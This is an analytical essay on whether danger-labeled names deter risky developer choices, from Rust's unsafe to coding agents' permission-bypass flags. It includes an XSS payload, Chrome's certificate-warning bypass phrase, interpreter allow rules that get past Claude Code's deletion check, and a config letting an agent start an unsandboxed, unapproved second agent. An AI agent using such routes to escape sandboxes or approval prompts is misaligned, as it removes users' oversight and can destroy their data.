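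### Does the word itself deter?

Höltervennhoff and colleagues think that Rust's community succeeds in discouraging unsafe code. Eighteen of their 26 interviewees said they avoided it or used it only when necessary, and 11 preferred safe code even if it was slower or more complex. But the researchers recruited only people who had used `unsafe`, most of whom they found by searching public projects, so the study excluded anyone whom the word had deterred completely. The interviewees were also describing their own habits to security researchers, which may have encouraged cautious answers.

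Sixteen of the Rust programmers called unsafe code scary or hard to write, or had a nagging feeling about it. Their reasons were that the code is difficult to get right and that its bugs are subtle. Both reasons would apply equally if the keyword were `unchecked` instead of `unsafe`.

A programmer who avoids unsafe code may be doing so to save effort, not out of fear of the name. Barney and Neto use the term "unsafe impedance" for the difficulty that a language puts in the way of unsafe code, and they rate Rust's as low because the programmer only has to type a keyword and a pair of braces. They count the visible keyword as part of that difficulty, so their rating doesn't separate the effect of the label from that of the effort. It also leaves out most of the work. To write the block properly, the programmer has to work out every condition that the compiler would normally check and make sure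 that the code always meets it.

Alarm does seem to have some influence. The developers who misunderstood what `unsafe` does were about as cautious as those who understood it. If caution came only from an accurate view of the risks, the two groups should have behaved differently. Similarly, the redesigned warning in the browser experiments turned many people back without making them understand the threat. Still, the Rust developers could have learned their caution from colleagues and documentation, and 26 interviews are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the groups.

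None of these studies compares `unsafe` with a neutral keyword for the same five operations, so none measures whether the word itself deters programmers. The evidence better supports the explanation that the keyword works as well as it does because it unlocks only a few operations, the compiler requires it, anyone can search for it, and most programs can leave the difficult parts to someone else's library. The word may also discourage optional uses, but programmers would have good reasons to avoid many of those anyway.

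Use of `unsafe` can also fall without a change to the keyword's name. One interviewee's project had less unsafe code than when it started, despite gaining features, because its developer had gradually learned that there was usually a safe alternative. Such cleanups seem to be uncommon, since 88% of respondents to McCormack and colleagues' survey rewrote code to remove `unsafe` only sometimes or never.

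## Do alarming names keep developers away from risky library calls and disabled certificate checks?

A Rust programmer who wants one of the five risky operations has to write `unsafe`, because the compiler accepts nothing else. Most libraries can't force developers to use the labeled call. A web developer who dislikes the name of React's raw HTML property can change the page through the browser instead, and a Python programmer who is wary of one encryption library can install another. Because developers have these alternatives, a frightening name on a library call has more chances to deter them, but they may switch to something worse.

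### React's property for raw HTML

Suppose a site built with React displays visitors' comments. The developer could write either of these lines:

```jsx
<p>{comment}</p>
<p dangerouslySetInnerHTML={{ __html: comment }} />
```

With the plain version, visitors see the comment exactly as its author typed it. With `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, the browser treats the comment as HTML, so links and bold text work, but so does this:

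```html
<img src="missing.png" onerror="attackerCode()">
```

The image doesn't exist, so the browser runs whatever code the attacker supplied for that case. The code runs for everyone who opens the page and has the same powers as the site's own scripts, so it can read what a visitor sees and act from the visitor's account. Security engineers call this cross-site scripting, or XSS. The usual defense is to sanitize the comment first, which means removing anything that could run. React's team called sanitizing "notoriously error-prone" in its older documentation.

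The team gave the name and the `__html` object different purposes. The name makes developers state that they are doing something unsafe, while the object can indicate that the HTML inside it is already sanitized. A site could have one function that sanitizes HTML and returns it in such an object, which the rest of the program would pass along. A reviewer would then check that function closely and question any such object built by hand elsewhere.

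The name `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` is just as alarming when the HTML is safe, and linters can also flag safe uses. Oxc's *react/no-danger* rule, like Biome's, prohibits the property outright. Its example of incorrect code inserts the fixed text "Hello World", which no attacker can change.

In egghead's video lesson *Using React's dangerouslySetInnerHTML*, the instructor tells viewers to start by complaining to everybody they can that using the property is a bad idea, and then demonstrates how to use it. The instructor also gives a second-hand explanation of the design, saying React's team believes that people do less of something if it is a little difficult. The older documentation describes the deterrent as fear rather than difficulty, and a developer who gives up on the property could be responding to either.

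There seems to be no published study of how many React developers avoid `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` because of its name, and counting its uses in public code couldn't reveal that number.

The label also covers only one way a React page can run an attacker's code. Abramov described two others that have no warning in their names. A profile page might link to whatever address a user entered, and if that address is `javascript:` followed by some code, the code runs when a visitor clicks the link. A developer might also copy all the fields of a user-supplied object onto a page element by writing `<div {...userData}>`. If an attacker can add a `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` field to that object, the site uses the labeled property even though a search of its code for that name finds nothing.

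Neither route is displacement, since developers add links because they need them, not to get around a label. But both routes limit what the label can achieve. React's team dealt with the `javascript:` route by adding an error for such addresses, one of the breaking changes listed in *React 19 Upgrade Guide* (Hanlon, 2024). The error protects developers who have never thought about the risk, whom a warning name on some other property can't reach.

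### "Or you will be fired"

Earlier versions of React exported an object with the library's most menacing name, `__SECRET_INTERNALS_DO_NOT_USE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED`. Outside programmers could use it to reach React's internals and do things that the official interface didn't allow, but React's developers could change the object in any release, which might break code that relied on it. That risk had nothing to do with security, but the case is still informative because it is hard to think of a more alarming name, and developers discussed their reactions to it in public.

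Several libraries used the object anyway. The introduction to its-fine, reposted as *a collection of escape hatches for react*, says openly that the library explores this object, and includes a joke that readers must want to hear "how safe and stable this all is". Recoil, Meta's library for managing an application's data, also relied on the object, even though Meta created React. In *React 19*, a developer who publishes as chantastic said that 12,000 files on GitHub refer to the object. That figure probably includes many copies of React's own code, so it doesn't show how many outside projects ignored the warning.

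The name did put some people off, though not the ones who had to type it. In a GitHub discussion, the developer igorkamyshev (2022) asked the maintainers of Preact Signals, a library that had used the object to connect to React, whether it was suitable for production. The question was technically reasonable, since a minor React update might break the library. Later comments were more directly about the name. One developer had found colleagues on a company's internal chat advising against Signals because it imported something with "such ominous naming". Another was excited about the library but didn't expect a boss to approve it with that name inside.

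These comments are the clearest sign in React's history that an alarming name can deter someone. They come from only a few people who cared enough to comment publicly, and the colleagues who advised against Signals might have objected to a dependence on React's internals under any name. Still, the pattern resembles that among Rust programmers, where a library's users dislike the label more than its authors do and push them to remove it. The maintainers of Signals removed the object, and one of them celebrated the end of "everyone's favorite internal property". In March 2023 they brought it back while working on the library's performance. They later kept it only as an option for backward compatibility and offered a different method for new projects.

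React 19 replaced the threat in the object's name with a consequence, so the name now ends in `_DO_NOT_USE_OR_WARN_USERS_THEY_CANNOT_UPGRADE`. Hanlon explained that the team renamed it to reflect that changes to React's internals might affect libraries that "ignore our pleas" not to use them. Nobody outside Meta could take the old threat literally, whereas the new name describes what may happen and who will be harmed. It may be a better warning, but the browser experiments give little reason to expect a large effect, since plainer and more specific wording barely changed what Chrome's users did.

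React's team didn't rely on the new name either. Hanlon announced that it would block access to the internals more aggressively in the future, and the disappearance of the old name was already causing trouble. phryneas (2024), in *Update the rehackt dependency to ^0.1.0*, described the problem for Apollo Client, a library that fetches data for web applications. Some tools that combine a program's files for the browser stop with an error if code refers to a missing export, so a library could break its users' builds just by checking for the old object. A new version of a helper library solved this by defining the old name and both of its replacements, one for browser code and one for server code.

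Another change that Tobbe proposed for Apollo Client looks for React's old internals object and uses the new one if the old one is missing. Tobbe had to type both warning names, one directly below the other. A more informative name does little to deter someone who has already decided that a library needs React's internals.

Recoil's users had fewer options. In *React 19 support*, RobinClowers (2024) reported that Recoil didn't work with the React 19 release candidate, and another user later posted an error message showing that the old object was undefined. Participants believed that Meta had abandoned Recoil. One suggested a patch to keep it running, but several recommended moving to other libraries, and the user who had posted the error reported that a rival called Jotai worked perfectly. Users had to choose between patching Recoil and leaving it once the object was missing, whereas the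 warning in the object's name had not forced that choice.

React changed the internals in the same release that renamed them, so the rename can't show whether the wording itself deters developers. A library might have stopped using the internals because the new name put its author off or because the old code no longer worked.

### The hazardous materials layer

The Python library `cryptography` labels a whole layer as hazardous. Its upper layer consists of "recipes", ready-made functions that leave developers with few or no choices. The lower layer contains the basic building blocks of encryption, which are easy to combine wrongly. The project calls this layer "hazmat", short for hazardous materials. The word is part of the package name, `cryptography.hazmat`, so it appears in the import lines of programs that use the package.

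The documentation puts a warning at the top of the hazmat pages. According to cryptography's *Primitives*, developers should use the module only if they are completely sure of what they are doing, because it is "full of land mines, dragons, and dinosaurs with laser guns". The project's documentation code generates this text from a template, and pages differ only in whether they add a link to a safer alternative. The same warning therefore covers both ciphers that are easy to misuse and message digests, short fingerprints of data that ordinary programs need all the time.

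A newcomer found that every available example of the library imported something from hazmat, and asked whether this conflicted with the warning. Angelico (2017), in *cryptography default_backend is "hazmat"?*, replied that it didn't necessarily. But a beginner who sees the word in every example has good reason to conclude that it is routine.

Another user in the same thread wanted to compute digests, use public-key encryption and store passwords safely, and found all three functions in hazmat. This user saw a choice between using parts of the library "documented as not suitable for me" and picking another library that claimed to be robust but might not be. The newcomer's question suggests that danger labels can normalize risky calls, while this complaint suggests that they can push developers to other libraries. Both problems arose because the safe layer was too small for common needs.

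For *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues recruited 256 Python programmers through GitHub and randomly assigned each one to one of five encryption libraries. Some participants had to create a single secret key, protect it with a password when storing it, and use it to encrypt and decrypt text. Others worked with a pair of keys, a public one for encrypting and a private one for decrypting, and also had to check a certificate. The researchers then graded each working solution for security.

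The version of `cryptography` that they tested had a recipe for creating a single key and encrypting text with it, but not for storing the key under a password. To do that, a program has to turn the password into an encryption key with a deliberately slow calculation, so an attacker can't try millions of passwords quickly. It should also mix in a random value, called a salt, so the attacker has to start again for each user. Participants could find a suitable function in the hazmat layer. PyNaCl, a rival library also designed to be easy to use, had no such function. PyCrypto, the most popular of the five libraries, was not presented as especially easy to use.

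| Errors in the single-key tasks | PyCrypto (41 people) | cryptography (39 people) | PyNaCl (29 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted text with a weak method | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Used no calculation to turn the password into a key | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Invented their own calculation | 11 | 3 | 17 |
| Used a fixed or empty salt | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Stored the key unencrypted | 4 | 7 | 2 |

The recipe worked as intended, since nobody who had it used a weak method to encrypt text. The password calculation is more relevant to danger labels. PyNaCl had no function for it, and 17 users invented their own method, often a simple one that an attacker could run quickly. Only three people did so with `cryptography`, which had a standard function behind a frightening name. Acar and colleagues attribute this to good documentation and to an example close to the one for encryption. For this task, a labeled and well-documented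 function was safer than no function, and the alarming name didn't stop most people from using it.

However, the label didn't help them use the function correctly. The warning about dinosaurs with laser guns urges caution without identifying which line of code needs it. Ten people chose a fixed salt, although the example in the documentation used a random one. The documentation didn't explain why the salt should be random.

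The results for the key-pair tasks, which required `cryptography`'s hazmat layer, seem less favorable to hazmat. On the single-key tasks, the odds that a working solution was secure were about 19 times as high with `cryptography` as with PyCrypto. On the key-pair tasks, the researchers' estimates imply that the odds were only about 1.5 times as high. The researchers suggest that the hazmat requirement caused the difference.

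The researchers' own error counts complicate this explanation. In the key-pair tasks, `cryptography` users made security errors only in checking the certificate. They made none in creating a key pair or encrypting with one, even though those tasks also relied mainly on hazmat. Participants struggled with certificate checking in every library. Only 22.4% of those given the task produced a working solution, and none of those solutions was secure. The difficulty of this one task may therefore explain the poor result better than the hazmat layer as a whole. The analysis includes only 19 people who did the key-pair tasks with `cryptography`, so neither explanation is certain.

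The warning also doesn't seem to have made its readers doubt their work. When the researchers asked `cryptography` users whether they had solved each task securely, the median answer was "agree" for both the key-pair and single-key tasks. Across all the libraries, participants produced 396 working solutions and believed 78 of them were secure when they were not.

Differences in completion rates could reflect deterrence. Of the people who agreed to take part, 48 of 136 finished the single-key tasks and reached the final survey with `cryptography`, the same as with PyCrypto. On the key-pair tasks, where hazmat was hard to avoid, 22 of 174 did so with `cryptography` and 37 of 175 with PyCrypto. Some people may have left because of the warning, but they may also have found the work too difficult, and the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. The experiment couldn't show whether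 the warning would drive people to other libraries, because the researchers had asked everyone to use the one assigned to them.

### Four names for skipping a certificate check

No participant securely completed the certificate-checking task, which most programs leave to a library. When a program opens an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate, and the program should check that a trusted authority signed it, that its dates are valid, and that it names the right server. Without these checks, someone who controls part of the network, such as a café's Wi-Fi, can pose as the server and read or alter everything the program sends.

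Developers often want to skip the check for a harmless reason. A test server on a company's own network may have a certificate that the company signed itself, and a careful program will refuse to connect to it. Popular tools offer very similar opt-outs for this under very different names:

| Tool | Opt-out | Characters | Warning word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, a Python library | `verify=False` | 12 | None |
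| curl | `--insecure` | 10 | "insecure" |
| Go's standard library | `InsecureSkipVerify: true` | 24 | "Insecure" |
| reqwest, a Rust library | `danger_accept_invalid_certs(true)` | 33 | "danger" |

All four opt-outs take a few seconds to type, but differences in how often developers use them could have causes other than their names. People use curl to try out a connection by hand, while a Rust library is more likely to end up in a finished program. The tools also warn at other times. Requests gives its opt-out the mildest name of the four, but a program that uses it prints a warning when it connects.

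No published study appears to have compared an alarming name with a neutral one for the same library opt-out when both took the same effort to use. The closest is the PyCrypto experiment by Gorski and colleagues, which randomized whether participants saw a printed warning with advice rather than varying a name.

A developer can also disable part of the check by accident, and a danger label can't deter someone who believes they are turning a protection on. In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), Georgiev and colleagues traced many such failures to confusing options. One was a setting in curl's programming library that controlled whether to compare the server's name with the certificate. The correct value was 2, but some programmers set it to `true`, which the library treated as 1, and at the time 1 didn't require the names to match.

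The best evidence on how often finished software lacks the certificate check comes from Android, where the effort required to disable it was not enough to keep the practice rare. Early versions of Android had no simple switch for accepting any certificate. Developers had to replace the checking code with code that approved everything, which takes more effort than any of the four opt-outs in the table, although they could copy the code from the web. In *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android* (2012), Fahl, Harbach and colleagues analyzed 13,500 popular free apps and found potentially vulnerable code in 1,074 of them, or 8%. They examined 100 apps by hand and intercepted the supposedly protected traffic of 41.

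*Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World* (2013), by the same group, reports the reasons developers gave for disabling certificate checks. Some had turned off the check to connect an app to a test server, then released the app without turning the check back on. Others didn't understand what the check protected against.

Forgotten test settings are a difficult case for deterrence. A developer who disables certificate checks for a test server on a private network takes little risk and can sensibly ignore a warning. The risk appears months later, when the app is released and nobody is reading that line. A release script can still search for `InsecureSkipVerify`, or just as easily for `verify=False`, but custom checking code is much harder to search for because each developer writes it differently.

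Google later gave Android developers a settings file to replace such code. The file includes a section for test settings that takes effect only in debugging builds, so developers can leave it in place without exposing the public. Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues examined 1,335,322 apps in *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (2021) and found that 99,212 had such a file. Among the apps with custom settings, 88.87% had weakened Android's default security, for instance by permitting unencrypted connections. Only 0.67% used the file to add certificate pinning, a stricter check.

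The 88.87% figure covers only apps with a settings file. Developers who are content with the default have little reason to write one, so those who do are mostly looking for an exception. About 7% of all the apps in the study had weakened settings. The researchers also found 5,511 recently published apps that still contained vulnerable certificate-checking code, although Google had announced that its app store would block them. They blamed poor support for developers, documentation that didn't make the risks clear, and weak checks by the store. The setting that permits unencrypted connections has a neutral name, `cleartextTrafficPermitted`, and nobody has tested whether an alarming name would have reduced its use.

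### Chrome's secret phrase

Developers who test servers also run into certificate warnings in the browser, and Chrome has a hidden opt-out from these warnings. Clicking on the warning page and typing a particular phrase opens the site. The typed letters don't appear on the screen, and the phrase can work even when the page has no link for continuing.

The original phrase for bypassing Chrome's certificate warning was "danger". The blog post *Chrome's SSL Bypass Cheatcode* reproduces the code from 2014, which compared each key the user pressed with the next letter of the word and started again after a mistake. In 2015 Adrienne Porter Felt, under the username felt, changed the phrase to "badidea" in *Change the interstitial bypass keyword*, without giving a reason. Felt also led the experiment on the warning's wording and layout.

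Lawrence (2017), in *Change the interstitial bypass keyword*, explained the next change by writing that the phrase had stayed the same for two years, that blogs and social media had made more people aware of it, and that a new one would "help prevent misuse". Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, accepted the change on January 3, 2018. One week later, Lawrence (2018), in *Rotate the interstitial bypass keyword*, changed the phrase again and gave the same explanation. According to a summary of thomascountz's blog post, *Exploring Chrome's SSL Bypass Code and Its Evolution*, the later phrases were "thisisnotsafe" and "thisisunsafe".

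People could use the opt-out only by typing one of these phrases, each worded as a warning, yet they still passed the phrases on. Chrome's engineers didn't publish figures on use, so we can't rule out that the wording put off some readers of those blogs. But the engineers evidently didn't trust the wording to keep use low. They relied on few people knowing the phrase, and when too many people had learned it, they changed it so that those people had to find the new one.

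Chromium lets a workplace administrator forbid employees to continue past certificate errors. An earlier change, *Extend the enterprise policy for SSL overrides to the "danger" command*, applied that ban to the secret phrase too, so employees under the ban can't use the phrase to bypass an error even if they know it and aren't frightened by it.

The current phrase, "thisisunsafe", has also spread. Authentic8, which sells a browser for online research, has a support page that explains step by step how to type it and describes the risks. Some people have come to rely on it for work. In *Thisisunsafe no longer working*, a user of Brave, a Chromium-based browser, complained that the phrase had stopped working on sites with self-signed or expired certificates. The user switched to Firefox or Safari to reach those sites and "to get any work done".

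## How do coding agents let users switch off approval, and how many do?

Anthropic has published usage counts for Claude Code that cover both the danger-labeled flag and the unlabeled allow rules that can replace it. These are the best available figures on how often developers use an opt-out with a frightening name, although each one counts something slightly different. Chrome's engineers never published how many people type the browser's secret phrase.

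### One task, with prompts and without

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to move a project to a new version of a library and repair whatever breaks. A run might go like this:

| Step | Manual mode | Bypass mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project's files | Runs | Runs |
| Edit the list of libraries | Asks | Runs |
| Download the new version with `npm install` | Asks | Runs |
| Run the tests with `npm test` | Asks | Runs |
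| Repair two files | Asks twice | Runs |
| Run the tests again | Asks | Runs |
| Delete an old build folder with `rm -rf build` | Asks | Runs |

The developer answers seven prompts in Manual mode, six if they choose "don't ask again" at the first test run, and none in bypass mode. Real tasks can involve more prompts. When Visual Studio Magazine (2026) tried GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, in VS Code with default approvals on, the agent stopped nine times in one task and 13 in another.

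Bypass mode keeps a few checks. A developer's rule forbidding a command still blocks it. The only remaining prompt is for deletions aimed at places like the home directory. In a terminal, if nobody answers within two minutes, the tool refuses the command so that an unattended session can continue. But bypass mode also lets the agent edit files that an allow rule for edits doesn't cover, such as those in a project's `.git` folder and the scripts that run whenever a terminal opens.

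Developers can't switch to bypass mode partway through a session unless they allowed it at the start. According to Anthropic's documentation, a variant of the flag, `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions`, makes the mode available without turning it on, so the developer can switch to it later with Shift+Tab. While the mode is active, the status bar shows "bypass permissions on".

Bypass mode's name doesn't suggest that making it available also affects Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent should propose changes without making them. In a terminal session with bypass mode available, Claude Code still tells the agent not to edit anything while planning, but if the agent tries to edit a file, the edit goes ahead without an approval prompt.

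### Codex's two controls

Claude Code's flag decides when the agent has to ask. In Codex, OpenAI separates that question from what the agent can reach.

Codex's sandbox mode determines what the agent's commands can do. With `read-only`, they can't change files. With `workspace-write`, they can change files in the project's folder but can't use the network. With `danger-full-access`, they have no limits. The approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask the user. Under `untrusted`, it asks before running anything except commands it recognizes as only reading data. Under `on-request`, it asks before going beyond the sandbox, and under `never`, it doesn't ask.

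| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `workspace-write` | `on-request` | Works freely in the project's folder and asks before going outside it or using the network |
| `workspace-write` | `never` | Does what it can within the same limits, without asking |
| `danger-full-access` | `never` | No limits and no questions |

The middle combination turns off approval but has no warning in its name. A warning is less necessary there because the sandbox still confines the agent. The danger label in Codex means the sandbox is off, while in Claude Code it means the approval prompts are off.

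The last combination is selected by a single flag, which can be written as `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` or `--yolo`. OpenAI lists the two names together, tagged "Elevated Risk" and described as "not recommended". Yet OpenAI also tells developers to use the flag, or `danger-full-access`, inside a Docker container if the container already isolates the agent and the sandbox can't run there, so some people who choose these danger-labeled options are following OpenAI's instructions.

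The sandbox also reduces how often Codex needs to ask for approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without an approval request. The other 720, about one in 14, would have interrupted a user who approved actions by hand.

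### The same choice under other names

Other makers have named and renamed this choice without much agreement on whether the name should warn anyone.

| Tool | Way to run without prompts | Danger label | Related names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | "dangerously" | `bypassPermissions` |
| Codex | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` | "dangerously" | `--yolo`, Full Access |
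| Antigravity CLI | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | "dangerously" | `always-proceed` |
| Gemini CLI | `--approval-mode yolo` | None | `--yolo` |
| Cursor | Run Everything | None | Formerly YOLO mode, then auto-run mode |
| Copilot in VS Code | Allow all | None | `/yolo`, `/autoApprove`; formerly Bypass Approvals |
| Copilot CLI | `--allow-all` | None | `--yolo` |

These settings differ in which protections they remove. In VS Code, for example, Allow all skips the prompts, but the sandbox still restricts terminal commands if the user has turned it on.

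The code editor Cursor originally gave its setting for skipping approval a joke name. In its changelog for December 17, 2024, Cursor (2024) announced "Yolo Mode", in which the agent could run terminal commands automatically. When a user of version 1.0 couldn't find the setting, a reply in the forum thread *Where is the YOLO mode configuration in 1.0?* explained that it was now called auto-run mode.

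Cursor's *Run Modes* describes the current choices. In Allowlist, only actions that are on the user's list or confined to the sandbox run without approval. In Auto-review, a second AI model checks calls that are neither listed nor sandboxed. In Run Everything, every call runs automatically, and Cursor recommends this mode to users who "accept the risk and want zero prompts".

In May 2026 Cursor also deprecated a mode called Ask Every Time. New users who want to approve every action themselves must choose Allowlist and leave the list empty, although the loosest option has its own menu entry.

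Cursor's renaming could have been a rough test of whether a mode's name affects how many people use it, because the company presumably has usage numbers from before and after. It doesn't seem to have published them. They would also be hard to interpret, because over the same period the feature went from running terminal commands to running every kind of tool.

Copilot's permission levels now have milder names. In its release notes for March 2026, GitHub (2026) listed three levels for VS Code: Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* now lists Manual permissions, Assisted permissions (in which a model judges each call) and Allow all. Unlike "Bypass Approvals", "Allow all" doesn't name the protection that the user loses. Autopilot has become a separate mode that approves every tool, retries after errors and answers the agent's own questions.

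Microsoft warns users in a dialog that appears the first time they select Allow all or Autopilot. Copilot sessions that run in a worktree, a second working copy of the same project, always use Allow all, so users can't choose an approval level for them.

Copilot's command-line version lets users switch off approval with `--allow-all` or `--yolo`. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* strongly recommends an isolated environment for these options and tells users never to set up an alias that applies one of them at every start. GitHub is concerned that the user would stop making a decision each time. `--allow-all` has no danger label, so an alias for it would not hide one.

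Google has moved some of its users the other way, from an option with a joking name to one with a warning in its name. Gemini CLI, its earlier command-line agent, had a YOLO mode. Google's *Core concepts* expands the name as "You Only Look Once" and describes the mode as "High risk, high speed". According to the documentation host Mintlify, Google deprecated the flag `--yolo` in favor of `--approval-mode yolo`, which takes more typing but keeps the joking name.

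On June 18, 2026, Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to individual accounts. It offers those users the Antigravity tools instead, according to *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. In Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, the tool permission is set to `request-review` and the sandbox is off. Documentation from the AI company Nous Research lists a more permissive setting, `always-proceed`, and a startup flag with the same name as Claude Code's, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

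Google's users thus have a danger-labeled flag and a neutrally named setting in one tool. At least one of them wanted the flag before it was widely known there. In *True YOLO Mode* (2026), a feature request about the Antigravity editor, a developer complained that confirmation dialogs still appeared with both "Turbo" mode and "Always Proceed" turned on. The developer, who listed an extension called `antigravity-auto-accept` in the setup, asked for an option "similar to Claude Code's --dangerously-skip-permissions flag" for users who understand the risks. For this developer, the frightening name was the standard way to describe a feature Google should offer.

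### A quarter of Claude Code sessions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on August 7, gives three main figures for June 2026:

| Share | Out of | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Interactive sessions | Starting in bypass mode |
| 62% | Users | Having used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command |
| 49.5% | Active command-line users | Having written an allow rule for shell commands by hand |

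The first figure is a share of sessions, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of users run in bypass mode. Suppose 10 of 100 users start 30 sessions each in bypass mode, while the other 90 start 10 sessions each in Manual mode. Then 300 of 1,200 sessions, or 25%, are in bypass mode, but only 10% of users run them. If the lightest users preferred bypass mode, the same 25% could come from far more than a quarter of all users.

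The 25% also leaves out some use of bypass mode. It excludes sessions that start in another mode and switch later, as well as scripted runs, where nobody is present to answer prompts and the developer has to approve actions in advance in some way.

The 62% includes both developers who once clicked "don't ask again" for `npm test` and developers who have worked in bypass mode for months. At most 62% of users have therefore tried bypass mode, but the figure doesn't show how many have.

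Anthropic released these figures while arguing that auto mode should replace manual approval, and they support its case by suggesting that many users had already given up on approving each action. It didn't publish sample sizes or explain how it collected the counts. There's no particular reason to doubt the figures, but Anthropic chose which ones to release, and it didn't release the number of people who use the flag.

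### Rules nearly as broad as the flag

The 49.5% includes narrow rules as well as broad ones. Anthropic adds that 5% "allow any shell command outright" and another 43% have rules for interpreters, such as `Bash(python:*)` or `Bash(node:*)`. It considers these interpreter rules essentially equivalent to allowing any shell command.

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, so permission to use one is permission to do almost anything. Someone who writes `Bash(python:*)` may be thinking of the project's own scripts. But the rule also matches this command, which deletes a folder of photos:

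```
python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('/home/ana/photos')"
```

Such a rule can even get past the prompt that remains in bypass mode. Claude Code protects the home directory by checking for the deletion commands `rm` and `rmdir`, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that other approved commands can also delete it.

Anthropic doesn't make clear what the 5% and the 43% are percentages of. If both refer to all active command-line users, then 48% of those users have a rule that lets the agent run practically anything. That would leave just 1.5% who wrote only narrow rules, which seems low, since a rule like `Bash(npm test)` is the obvious first one to write. If both refer to the 49.5% of active users who wrote rules, the share with such a broad rule falls to about 24% of active users. The wording ("another 43%") fits the first reading slightly better, but the two results differ enough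 that the share is best given as a range, from about a quarter to about a half.

Anthropic also reports that "that share" was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, but doesn't specify which share it means. That is fast for any of the shares. Existing users may be writing more rules, or new users may be writing them sooner.

Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where "a sizable minority of users" in internal traffic let Codex run, without approval, every command that begins with `python`. They give no percentage, and OpenAI's employees probably know more about agents than most customers do. In Codex, such a rule also lets those commands run outside the sandbox.

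The same researchers describe one configuration file that always allowed the command `codex exec --yolo`. That rule let an agent working under normal restrictions start a second agent with no sandbox or approval prompts. The rule contains no danger label because its author used the flag's short name, `--yolo`.

The two companies' findings agree, so broad rules are less likely to be a quirk of Claude Code's settings. But both companies published their findings to explain why they had built a replacement for manual approval.

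### Do users change, or do cautious users leave?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used "full auto-approve" in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. The data cover interactive sessions by users who signed up after September 19, 2025.

Anthropic describes the rise as gradual and believes it reflects "a steady accumulation of trust". It adds that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise may come from users who always wanted the agent to be more independent but took a while to configure it that way.

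The curve could also rise without any user changing their behavior. A user who signed up on the first eligible day and reached 750 sessions by the day of publication would have averaged about five sessions a day, weekends included. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new users are enthusiasts who auto-approve in 45% of their sessions, and the other 900 do so in 17%. The average for new users is about 20%. If only the enthusiasts stay long enough to reach 750 sessions, the average at that point is 45%, even though they auto-approve no more often than when they started.

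Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th to separate these explanations, and it doesn't report having done so. Even that comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of experience, because users may also have had a better model and a better version of the tool by their 750th session.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

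Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking each action beforehand and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible and would make the rise in auto-approval less worrying. But someone who has turned off the prompts can't reject a command before it runs, so interrupting is the main way left to stop the agent. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how closely people were watching during the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt.

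Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is compatible with the rise in interruptions per turn, because the units and the people are different, but it suggests that users don't always step in more as they gain experience.

The February and June figures don't form a trend because they measure different things. In February, Anthropic measured sessions without manual approval among recent sign-ups, grouped by experience. In June, it counted how many of all interactive sessions started in one particular mode. Developers would seem more cautious in June if its 25% were compared with the experienced users' 40%, but less cautious if it were compared with the newcomers' 20%. Between the two dates, Anthropic also introduced auto mode,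 which let people avoid most prompts without using bypass mode.

### Did the label push people toward rules?

If danger labels push users toward unlabeled ways of switching off approval, broad allow rules are the kind of setting they would turn to. Many developers have such a rule on either reading of Anthropic's figures.

That doesn't show that the flag's name led people to use broad rules instead. Anthropic hasn't published how many of the people with broad rules have also used bypass mode. If most have, they use the rules in addition to the flag, not in place of it.

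The danger label may not be why a developer writes `Bash(python:*)` by hand instead of setting `bypassPermissions` as the default mode. Both lines go in the same kind of settings file and take about the same effort, and neither contains a danger word. A developer who knew of both may have chosen the rule because it looks narrower, or because Manual mode would still ask before editing files. The label could still have played a part if the developer saw the flag first and then avoided everything connected with it. The one-time warning dialog could have had the same effect.

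Codex gives a second reason to doubt that people write broad rules mainly because the unrestricted option has a frightening name. Microsoft describes a Codex menu in VS Code where that option has the milder name Full Access, yet OpenAI's staff still wrote broad rules for `python`. If a frightening name were the main cause, such rules should be less common where a milder name is available. Without percentages from OpenAI, we can't tell whether they are.

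A simpler explanation for both products is that people remove prompts one command at a time because that is how the prompts appear, starting with the commands they approve most often. In many projects, those commands begin with `python` or `node`. VS Code's prompts encourage the same approach more safely by suggesting a short piece of the command, such as `npm run build`, to approve for future sessions. If this explanation is right, people would create these rules even if the flag were called `--skip-permissions`, so the number of rules is weak evidence about deterrence.

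The 25% is an incomplete measure of exposure because it excludes Manual mode sessions with a rule that allows every shell command or every Python program.

### After the default changed

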